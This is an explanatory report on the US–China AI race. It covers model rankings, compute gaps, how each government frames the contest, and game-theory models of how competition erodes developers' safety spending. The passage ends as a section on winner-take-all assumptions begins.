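# The race for AI supremacy, and whether a leading AI could anticipate its rivals

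## Who is competing, for what, and where they stand

In an AI race, each side speeds up its development of artificial intelligence because it fears a rival will gain an important advantage by being first. The phrase usually covers two overlapping contests. A handful of companies, most of them American, compete to build and sell the most capable general-purpose AI. The United States and China compete for technological leadership, and both governments rely mainly on private companies to deliver it.

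Both contests center on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, calls GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the company's "new frontier model". A model that led the field a year ago is usually well behind the frontier today.

### The companies and their models

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens in China. On current test scores, the three American companies are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company, compete with them.

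DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, was little known before early 2025, when its sudden success wiped $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and Z.ai makes GLM. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts Doubao's monthly users at 345 million. China's hopes of supplying its own chips rest largely on those designed by Huawei.

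Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) of many of their models, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models instead.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently of their makers, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. On 27 October 2026 some of the leading companies stood as follows.

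| Company | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

Three weeks later, on 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above the older Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was third with 60, and Claude Opus 5.5, first in October, had dropped to fourth with 59.

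An overall score also hides which models do best on individual tests. In October, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. One of the six was a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks through a computer's command line. The ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, not those that companies are still developing in private.

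### What they hope to gain

The companies are competing most directly for revenue. They charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model writes. The companies hope to earn more by selling finished work, since a system that could do most office work would have a market the size of the world's office payroll.

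A small gap in such a market can be expensive even for the company ahead, which can charge a premium only while no rival comes close. Artificial Analysis found that, in October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task.

Private investment in AI is 23 times larger in the United States than in China, at $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), an account of Stanford University's yearly survey of the field. These figures leave out what the Chinese state spends.

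The US and Chinese governments also want the economic growth, and both have published their ambitions. China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Analysts disagree about whether the two governments have the same goal.

Military power is the second prize. Armed forces want AI to sift intelligence, plan operations, steer drones, and attack or defend computer networks. Of these uses, hacking is the one with some public measurements. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, checks whether a model can turn a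 known software flaw into a complete working attack.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. This gap was much wider than in general rankings at the time. The scores date from July, and Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so they are a poor guide to the standings in December.

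Political influence is harder to measure. A country whose schools, ministries and businesses run on foreign AI depends on the supplier for updates and inherits the supplier's choices about what the model will discuss. The American plan of 2025 therefore includes exporting a full package of chips, models and software to allies. Chinese developers reach foreign users through open-weight models that are free to download.

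*As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that both countries are still racing to build more powerful models while expressing their own concerns about the risks.

### How far China's models trail

The competitor with the more capable AI is the leader, and a competitor behind it is a follower. One way to measure the gap between them is by how long the follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures this with its own capabilities index, which combines results from many tests. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

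More recent figures are lower, but they compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with America. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, but others, including Ergo, are American.

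The gap looks almost closed by other measures. The Next Web reported in April that the Stanford survey put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

The gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model depends heavily on the test. It grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October. The firm removed questions that most models now get right, added harder tasks, and moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or answers. Good models all score near the top on easy questions, and public questions can end up in training data, so the 12-point gap is probably the better guide to difficult work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and Kimi K3.1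 Pro scored 34%.

Together, the measurements in months put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind at the end of 2026. The gap may soon grow, partly because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months.

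### How far China's computing power trails

Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the performance of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910C equals about 0.76 H100s and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2.5, so it takes more than three of the Huawei chips to match one B200.

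The most detailed public comparison covers two sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Huawei does not publish what is inside, so they bought satellite photographs and counted and measured the cooling units on the buildings. From this they worked out how much heat the units could remove, and hence how much electricity the computers could draw. Blurred fan blades showed which buildings were running. The researchers inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

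Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger, in China, had about 7% of its capacity. The gap has widened since. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, puts the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which reduces Horinger's share to 5.5%. The satellite method is rough, and the researchers' 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

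SpaceXAI and Anthropic compete over models, but both use the chips in Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI owns and rents to Anthropic.

Horinger is growing, but slowly by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, that capacity would double twice by early 2028, to about 5.9 million H100-equivalents, and Horinger would have 2.4% as much.

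Comparing two buildings doesn't measure the gap between two countries, and at least two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. A comparison of chip makers gives a broader view. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and finds that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. This doesn't measure the national gap exactly either, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei is not China's only source of chips.

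The gap between the United States and China is much smaller in buildings and electricity. Everlyn and colleagues count 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one, though these totals include data centres that do no AI work. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI. China currently has enough power to run its good chips, but too few of the chips themselves.

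### Four ideas for describing the contest

AI developers divide their chips, money and staff between making a model more capable and making it safer. Safety investment is the share they spend on reducing the model's risks. For example, a company makes a safety investment when it holds back a finished model for a month while staff check whether it would help someone build a weapon. The cost includes a month of lost sales.

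Recursive self-improvement means that AI does a growing share of the research that produces the next, more capable AI. Suppose a model discovers a cheaper way to train models. Its developer uses the savings to train a stronger successor, which finds the next improvement sooner. If this loop ran fast enough, a three-month lead in the race could grow instead of shrinking. Developers and outside researchers already test how much AI research current models can do.

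The third idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Take two shops that each earn 500 a week when both close on Sundays. Opening costs a shop 50, and a shop that opens alone draws 100 of trade away from the other, so it earns 550 while its neighbour earns 400. If both open, neither draws trade from the other and each earns 450. Both opening is the equilibrium, because a shop that closed alone would fall from 450 to 400. Both shops would earn more if both stayed closed, so an equilibrium can be stable and still be worse for everyone than another set of choices.

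The security dilemma, an older idea from international relations, arises when one state takes a step to protect itself and a rival, unable to tell whether the step is defensive, arms in response. Both may end up less safe than before. For example, a government that trains an AI model to find flaws in its own power grid's software, so that engineers can repair them, also has a model that can find flaws in another country's grid software. The other government sees this capability and has to guess what it is for.

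## Whether the United States and China are running the same race

A contest over AI is properly called a race only when the sides want the same prize, whoever reaches it first gains much more than whoever comes second, and each side changes its speed in response to the other. The contest to land people on the Moon in the 1960s met all three conditions. Both governments had the same goal, most of the prestige went to the first to arrive, and each government spent more because the other did.

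Other contests have only some of these features. In an arms race, each side builds weapons in response to the other, but there is no finish line, so the first country to own 1,000 missiles may still fall behind later. Companies in an ordinary market also watch each other closely, but the second-largest carmaker can do good business for decades. When a technology spreads slowly through an economy, as electricity did, a country's gains depend mainly on how well its own factories use it, and it loses little when a neighbour makes progress.

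The difference affects policy, because a government that believes it is in a race has reason to hurry and to hold its rival back, while one that expects the gains to come from wide use has more reason to train workers and bring prices down.

### The evidence for a shared prize

American leaders have explicitly described AI as a race to be won. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in ..." (quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

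In March 2026, China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, the government's main policy document up to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. He also saw strong similarities to the American plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and use. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), Beijing promised "extraordinary measures" to support its bid for global leadership. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, unmanned vehicles and networked information.

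VandeHei (2026) concludes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that the U.S. and Chinese governments both expect the country with the most powerful AI to set global standards and gain an economic and military advantage.

Some of the Chinese wording is weaker evidence than it looks. Chorzempa cites a passage about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, that passage appears in an opening survey of China's whole situation, long before the AI chapters. Those chapters also contain competitive language, but it concerns the use of AI, as in the aim to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

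### Where Beijing puts the weight

People in Washington usually see the finish line as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at most mental work, or as superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the belief that whoever gets there first gains a permanent advantage. That belief rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* explains that if automating AI research is the decisive step, whoever does it first wins.

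China's official targets, by contrast, are for adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which aims for adoption of AI agents and "smart terminal devices", such as AI-equipped phones, cars and robots, to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. VandeHei overstates this target when he describes it as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, because it covers only agents and devices.

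The five-year plan continues the same programme. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, including ordinary uses such as school tutoring and managing crop disease. It mentions general AI in one clause, about "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

Analysts disagree about how much that clause means. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which suggests growing interest. Transformer considers the wording cautious and adds that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a historical turning point.

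How the government uses its chips is probably better evidence. A state-led sprint to AGI would need a lot of computing power in one place, and Transformer found no concerted move to centralize it. China is building a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says in the DigiChina forum that it is meant to send work to underused data centres. That helps many users share scarce chips but does little for a single enormous training run. However, the plan also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, so Beijing has kept the option open.

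Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical products, partly because American export controls leave them short of chips. American Affairs suggests that the Chinese state may instead have chosen this approach because it sincerely believes that is where the benefits of AI will come from.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour while chips are scarce, so they are easier to tell apart when more become available. Chan mentions that after Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to give its own chip industry priority. A government convinced that the first to AGI takes everything would probably have bought all the chips it could get. But Beijing might still expect a long race and want a supply that Washington can't cut off.

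Some Chinese companies are closer to the American view. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI as a turning point. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". It calls Chinese AI companies "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect human-level AI but not something vastly beyond it.

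The American side is divided too. Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. That is a contest for market share with no finish line, and Chinese developers who give their models away are already competing in it.

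Official vocabulary has become a poor guide to whether the United States and China are running the same race. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 talks to call AI "super intelligence". In a government statement, the term may now mean AI of any kind.

There is strong evidence that each side reacts to the other, which is the remaining part of the definition. The United States imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022 to slow China down. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, also writing in the DigiChina forum, points out that Chinese planners drafted the previous five-year plan before those controls and the new one is much more explicit about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks cited it as proof that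 Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI.

The two governments respond to each other as rivals and want many of the same benefits, but a common finish line is much harder to find. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) compares the American effort to sprints and the Chinese one to a marathon. The comparison fits the official documents fairly well, but it fits the companies less well because several in both countries are trying to build AGI.

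### How the race story spread in Washington

Transformer traces the American fear of losing to China back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official came to believe the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

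Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell AI to the armed forces, used a similar argument to press for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The department's request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

By 2024 investors were citing China as a reason to oppose regulation. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests before companies released powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the 2025 AI plan, to support requests such as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data.

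Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls, arguing that China could overtake America by building powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If the need to beat China can justify both selling chips and withholding them, it gives a government little guidance on which to do.

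The race story can be true even if some of the people who promote it profit from it. Transformer accepts that some of its advocates are sincere, and Graylin, who questions much of American strategy, still calls the competition real. Beijing has its own interests too, since the country that is behind has the most to gain from the leader's cooperation. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. The state news agency Xinhua (新华社) repeated the line in its commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026).

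A speaker's motive is a reason to check a claim against evidence from other sources. China's own plans support the claim that it wants to lead the world in AI, but they give much less support to the claim that it is racing to build AGI. Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project remains the weakest of the three.

### How belief in a race can start one

A false belief that there is a race can start one, because of the security dilemma. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to speed up AI development or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 10. If both speed up, each gets 4, because they spend more and take more risks. If only one speeds up, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. A government that wrongly expects its rival to speed up therefore has reason to speed up too, which gives the rival reason to do the same.

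Neither government wants a race here, since both do best if both hold back. But holding back is safe only if the other side does the same. Let *p* be one government's estimate of the chance that its rival will speed up. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and speeding up is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. The two values are equal when *p* is one third.

If the government sees a 20% chance that its rival will speed up, holding back is worth 8 and speeding up 7.2, so it holds back. At 50%, holding back is worth 5 and speeding up 6, so it speeds up. Only its estimate of the rival has changed, not its goals. The rival then sees the faster programme, raises its own estimate, and speeds up as well. Both holding back and both speeding up are Nash equilibria, and what each side believes about the other determines which one they reach.

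Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed in a "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so intelligence analysts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet industry could build.

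| Source of the figure | Period it refers to | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 1960 | 100 |
| US intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number | 1961 | about 4 |

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in the 1960 presidential election. By then the first American spy satellites were returning photographs, and in February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The next month Kennedy still asked Congress to expand the missile programme. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

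The Soviet Union, which really was behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962. It then built intercontinental ones so quickly that it had more than the United States by 1970. The false estimate was only one cause of this. The American armed services wanted more missiles in any case, and Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion. But the estimate helped create the contest it described, and Khrushchev's bluff made the estimate easier to believe.

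AI shows signs of the same process. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just after the White House released its AI plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival. It also blamed export controls and exclusive blocs for a loss of trust that has held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Americans who oppose a slowdown make the matching case that the United States can't slow down because China won't, which Thorbecke calls the "but-China" argument.

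Photographs eventually disproved the missile gap, because a launch site is large and easy to recognise from above. Satellites can also show roughly how much computing power a data centre holds, as they did at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but not what model the chips are training or how capable it is. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could therefore last much longer.

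## Why competitors spend less on safety than they would alone

A developer with no rivals could test a new model for as long as it liked. Once it has a rival, each month of testing may lose it the lead, because the rival could release a better model first. Game theorists have tried to work out how much safety competitors give up under this pressure, and what makes the loss larger or smaller.

### The 2013 model

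*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, a number representing its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

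After that, only the winner's precautions matter. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

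A team on its own would choose a safety level of 1, since it wins whatever its score. Now suppose two teams compete, and each knows the other's capability. Let *d* be the leader's capability advantage and *s* its safety level.

The follower can accept second place or cut its own precautions until it overtakes the leader. Second place is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. To overtake from *d* behind, the follower needs a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and overtaking is worth almost exactly that amount.

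The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − *d* is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later derived it as a special case of a more general model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023).

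With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%.

A more careful leader would lose the race. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5. The follower could then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way would be worth more to the follower than the 0.25 it would get from second place.

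If the two teams are exactly level, the formula gives a safety level of 0 and certain disaster, even when enmity is only 0.01. The result is so extreme because the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Two petrol stations on the same road can similarly undercut each other by a penny at a time until neither makes a profit.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when chance sets each team's capability, with every value from 0 to a maximum, µ, equally likely. A high µ means that skill counts for more than risk-taking. They compared three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

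| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Only own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because losing is worse for them. Adding teams usually raises it too. When everyone's capability is known, the top two teams in a larger field are likely to be closer together, so the leader can take fewer precautions without being overtaken.

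When no capabilities are known, the reason is instead that a team's own carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and each of *n* equal teams wins just one time in *n*. Each team chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped at 1. At full enmity, that is 1 for two teams and 0.4 for five.

Information about capabilities can also lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows nothing about its own strength can't tell whether cutting precautions would win the race or spoil a victory it would have had anyway. If it learns that it is weak, it knows that taking risks is its best hope. If every team knows every team's capability, even a very capable leader cuts its precautions if it discovers a rival just behind it.

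Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning true information that does harm when people learn it. But the information sometimes lowers the risk. If µ and enmity are both 0.5, two teams face a 78% risk when each knows only its own capability and a 67% risk when each also knows the other's.

Adding teams can also reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from a weak team winning, which is less likely when there are more teams. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

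### When it helps to know how strong a rival is

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubted that the better team always wins, since research involves luck. In their model of two states, a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, and how much depends on what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 50% of the time at a decisiveness of 0, 77% at 6, and 98% at 20. In the 2013 model, decisiveness is infinite, so the team with the higher score always wins.

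This change reverses the result about information over much of the range. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness was above about 6, and safer when it was below that.

When states know each other's strength, unevenly matched states compete less, while closely matched ones cut their precautions. As luck becomes more important, a state gains less by cutting precautions, and rivals who know they are closely matched quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength become careful more slowly.

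Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. They cite the supposed missile gap, when the United States hurried because it wrongly believed it was far behind. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret, built its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and set off no race. By contrast, President Eisenhower had given the speed of America's satellite programme low priority until Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was ahead. The United States launched its first satellite four months later.

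These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't test it. Most are about how fast a state moved or how much it built, with little evidence on what happened to its precautions.

The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments thought a bomb was achievable. The United States greatly increased its spending on the bomb and went ahead with the first test in 1945, even though some physicists still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations had shown this was improbable.

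AI falls between the public and private cases. Anyone can look up the test scores of released models, but companies know much less about the models their rivals are still developing. Whether it would be safer to reveal more depends on how much a small lead is worth. Recursive self-improvement would make a small lead worth more, because the lead could then grow, and the 2013 warning about information would apply more strongly.

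### Whether the follower is the dangerous one

In the 2013 model, a close race is always the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) found that this isn't always true when competitors choose repeatedly. In their model, two states decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state with more knowledge can also deploy a weaker, safer version than it could build. Waiting reduces the risk of an accident, but the rival may deploy first.

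If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to have a real chance of winning, the follower deploys it at once despite the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that the shared risk then falls if the follower catches up, because with more knowledge it can deploy something equally powerful that it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to win, it waits, and the shared risk rises as the follower catches up.

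Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is losing but could still win by taking a shortcut is the most tempted to take one. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up.

They also found that making a technology safer can raise the total risk, because states may respond by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries an 18% chance of disaster, the follower holds back. If researchers reduce that chance to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further safety improvements reduce the risk again.

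Enmity is more straightforward. In their model, as in the 2013 one, more enmity never makes the race safer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on how people behave in such a race. It analysed the decisions of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices added to the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

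The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when their rival had just chosen it, and this was the most reliable predictor in a further, unplanned analysis. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe development, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

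The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so players faced no shared disaster. The experiment is clearer evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that followers are reckless.

### How the number of competitors matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

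They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe win is worth 100 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −300, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

But if two others are racing anyway, a firm that stays out still faces the catastrophe and expects −120. If it joins without changing the risk, it has a one-in-three chance of the prize and expects −100. In a summary from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda likewise explains that firms race "because other firms are racing".

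More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. With few competitors, extra resources can leave a firm enough for both speed and safety, which complicates proposals to limit computing power.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar problem. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, so in this model labs become less safe by leaving too little time for that research.

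| Situation | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and set the value of a head start so that three labs would spend 50% on capability research. The figures therefore aren't forecasts, and the table is more useful for comparing situations than for judging the risk in any one of them.

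Gan also separates two easily confused causes of lower safety spending. By moving faster, a lab might win a prize that would otherwise go to a rival. The lab also counts only part of the danger its speed creates, because the other labs bear the rest.

If speed no longer helped win the prize, the risk with three labs would fall from 75% to 12%. If each lab instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. The prize matters more in this example, but the risk reaches 75% only when labs both race for the prize and ignore some of the danger they create.

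Openness can remove both. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. By contrast, teams in the 2013 model learn how strong their rivals are but not how to match them. Publication would be less effective in practice than in Gan's model, since labs publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read the findings.

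Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in some models but not in others. In earlier work, Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that each further one makes the players less reckless. The results differ partly because the models make different assumptions about new competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that a new competitor takes a share of a fixed pool, while Gan assumes that it brings its own computing power. There is therefore more reason to worry about going from one developer to two than from four to five.

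### Whether there is only one winner

The 2013 model assumes that the winner takes everything. That doesn't describe today's market, where the top-ranked AI system can lose its place within weeks and companies with lower-ranked systems stay in business.

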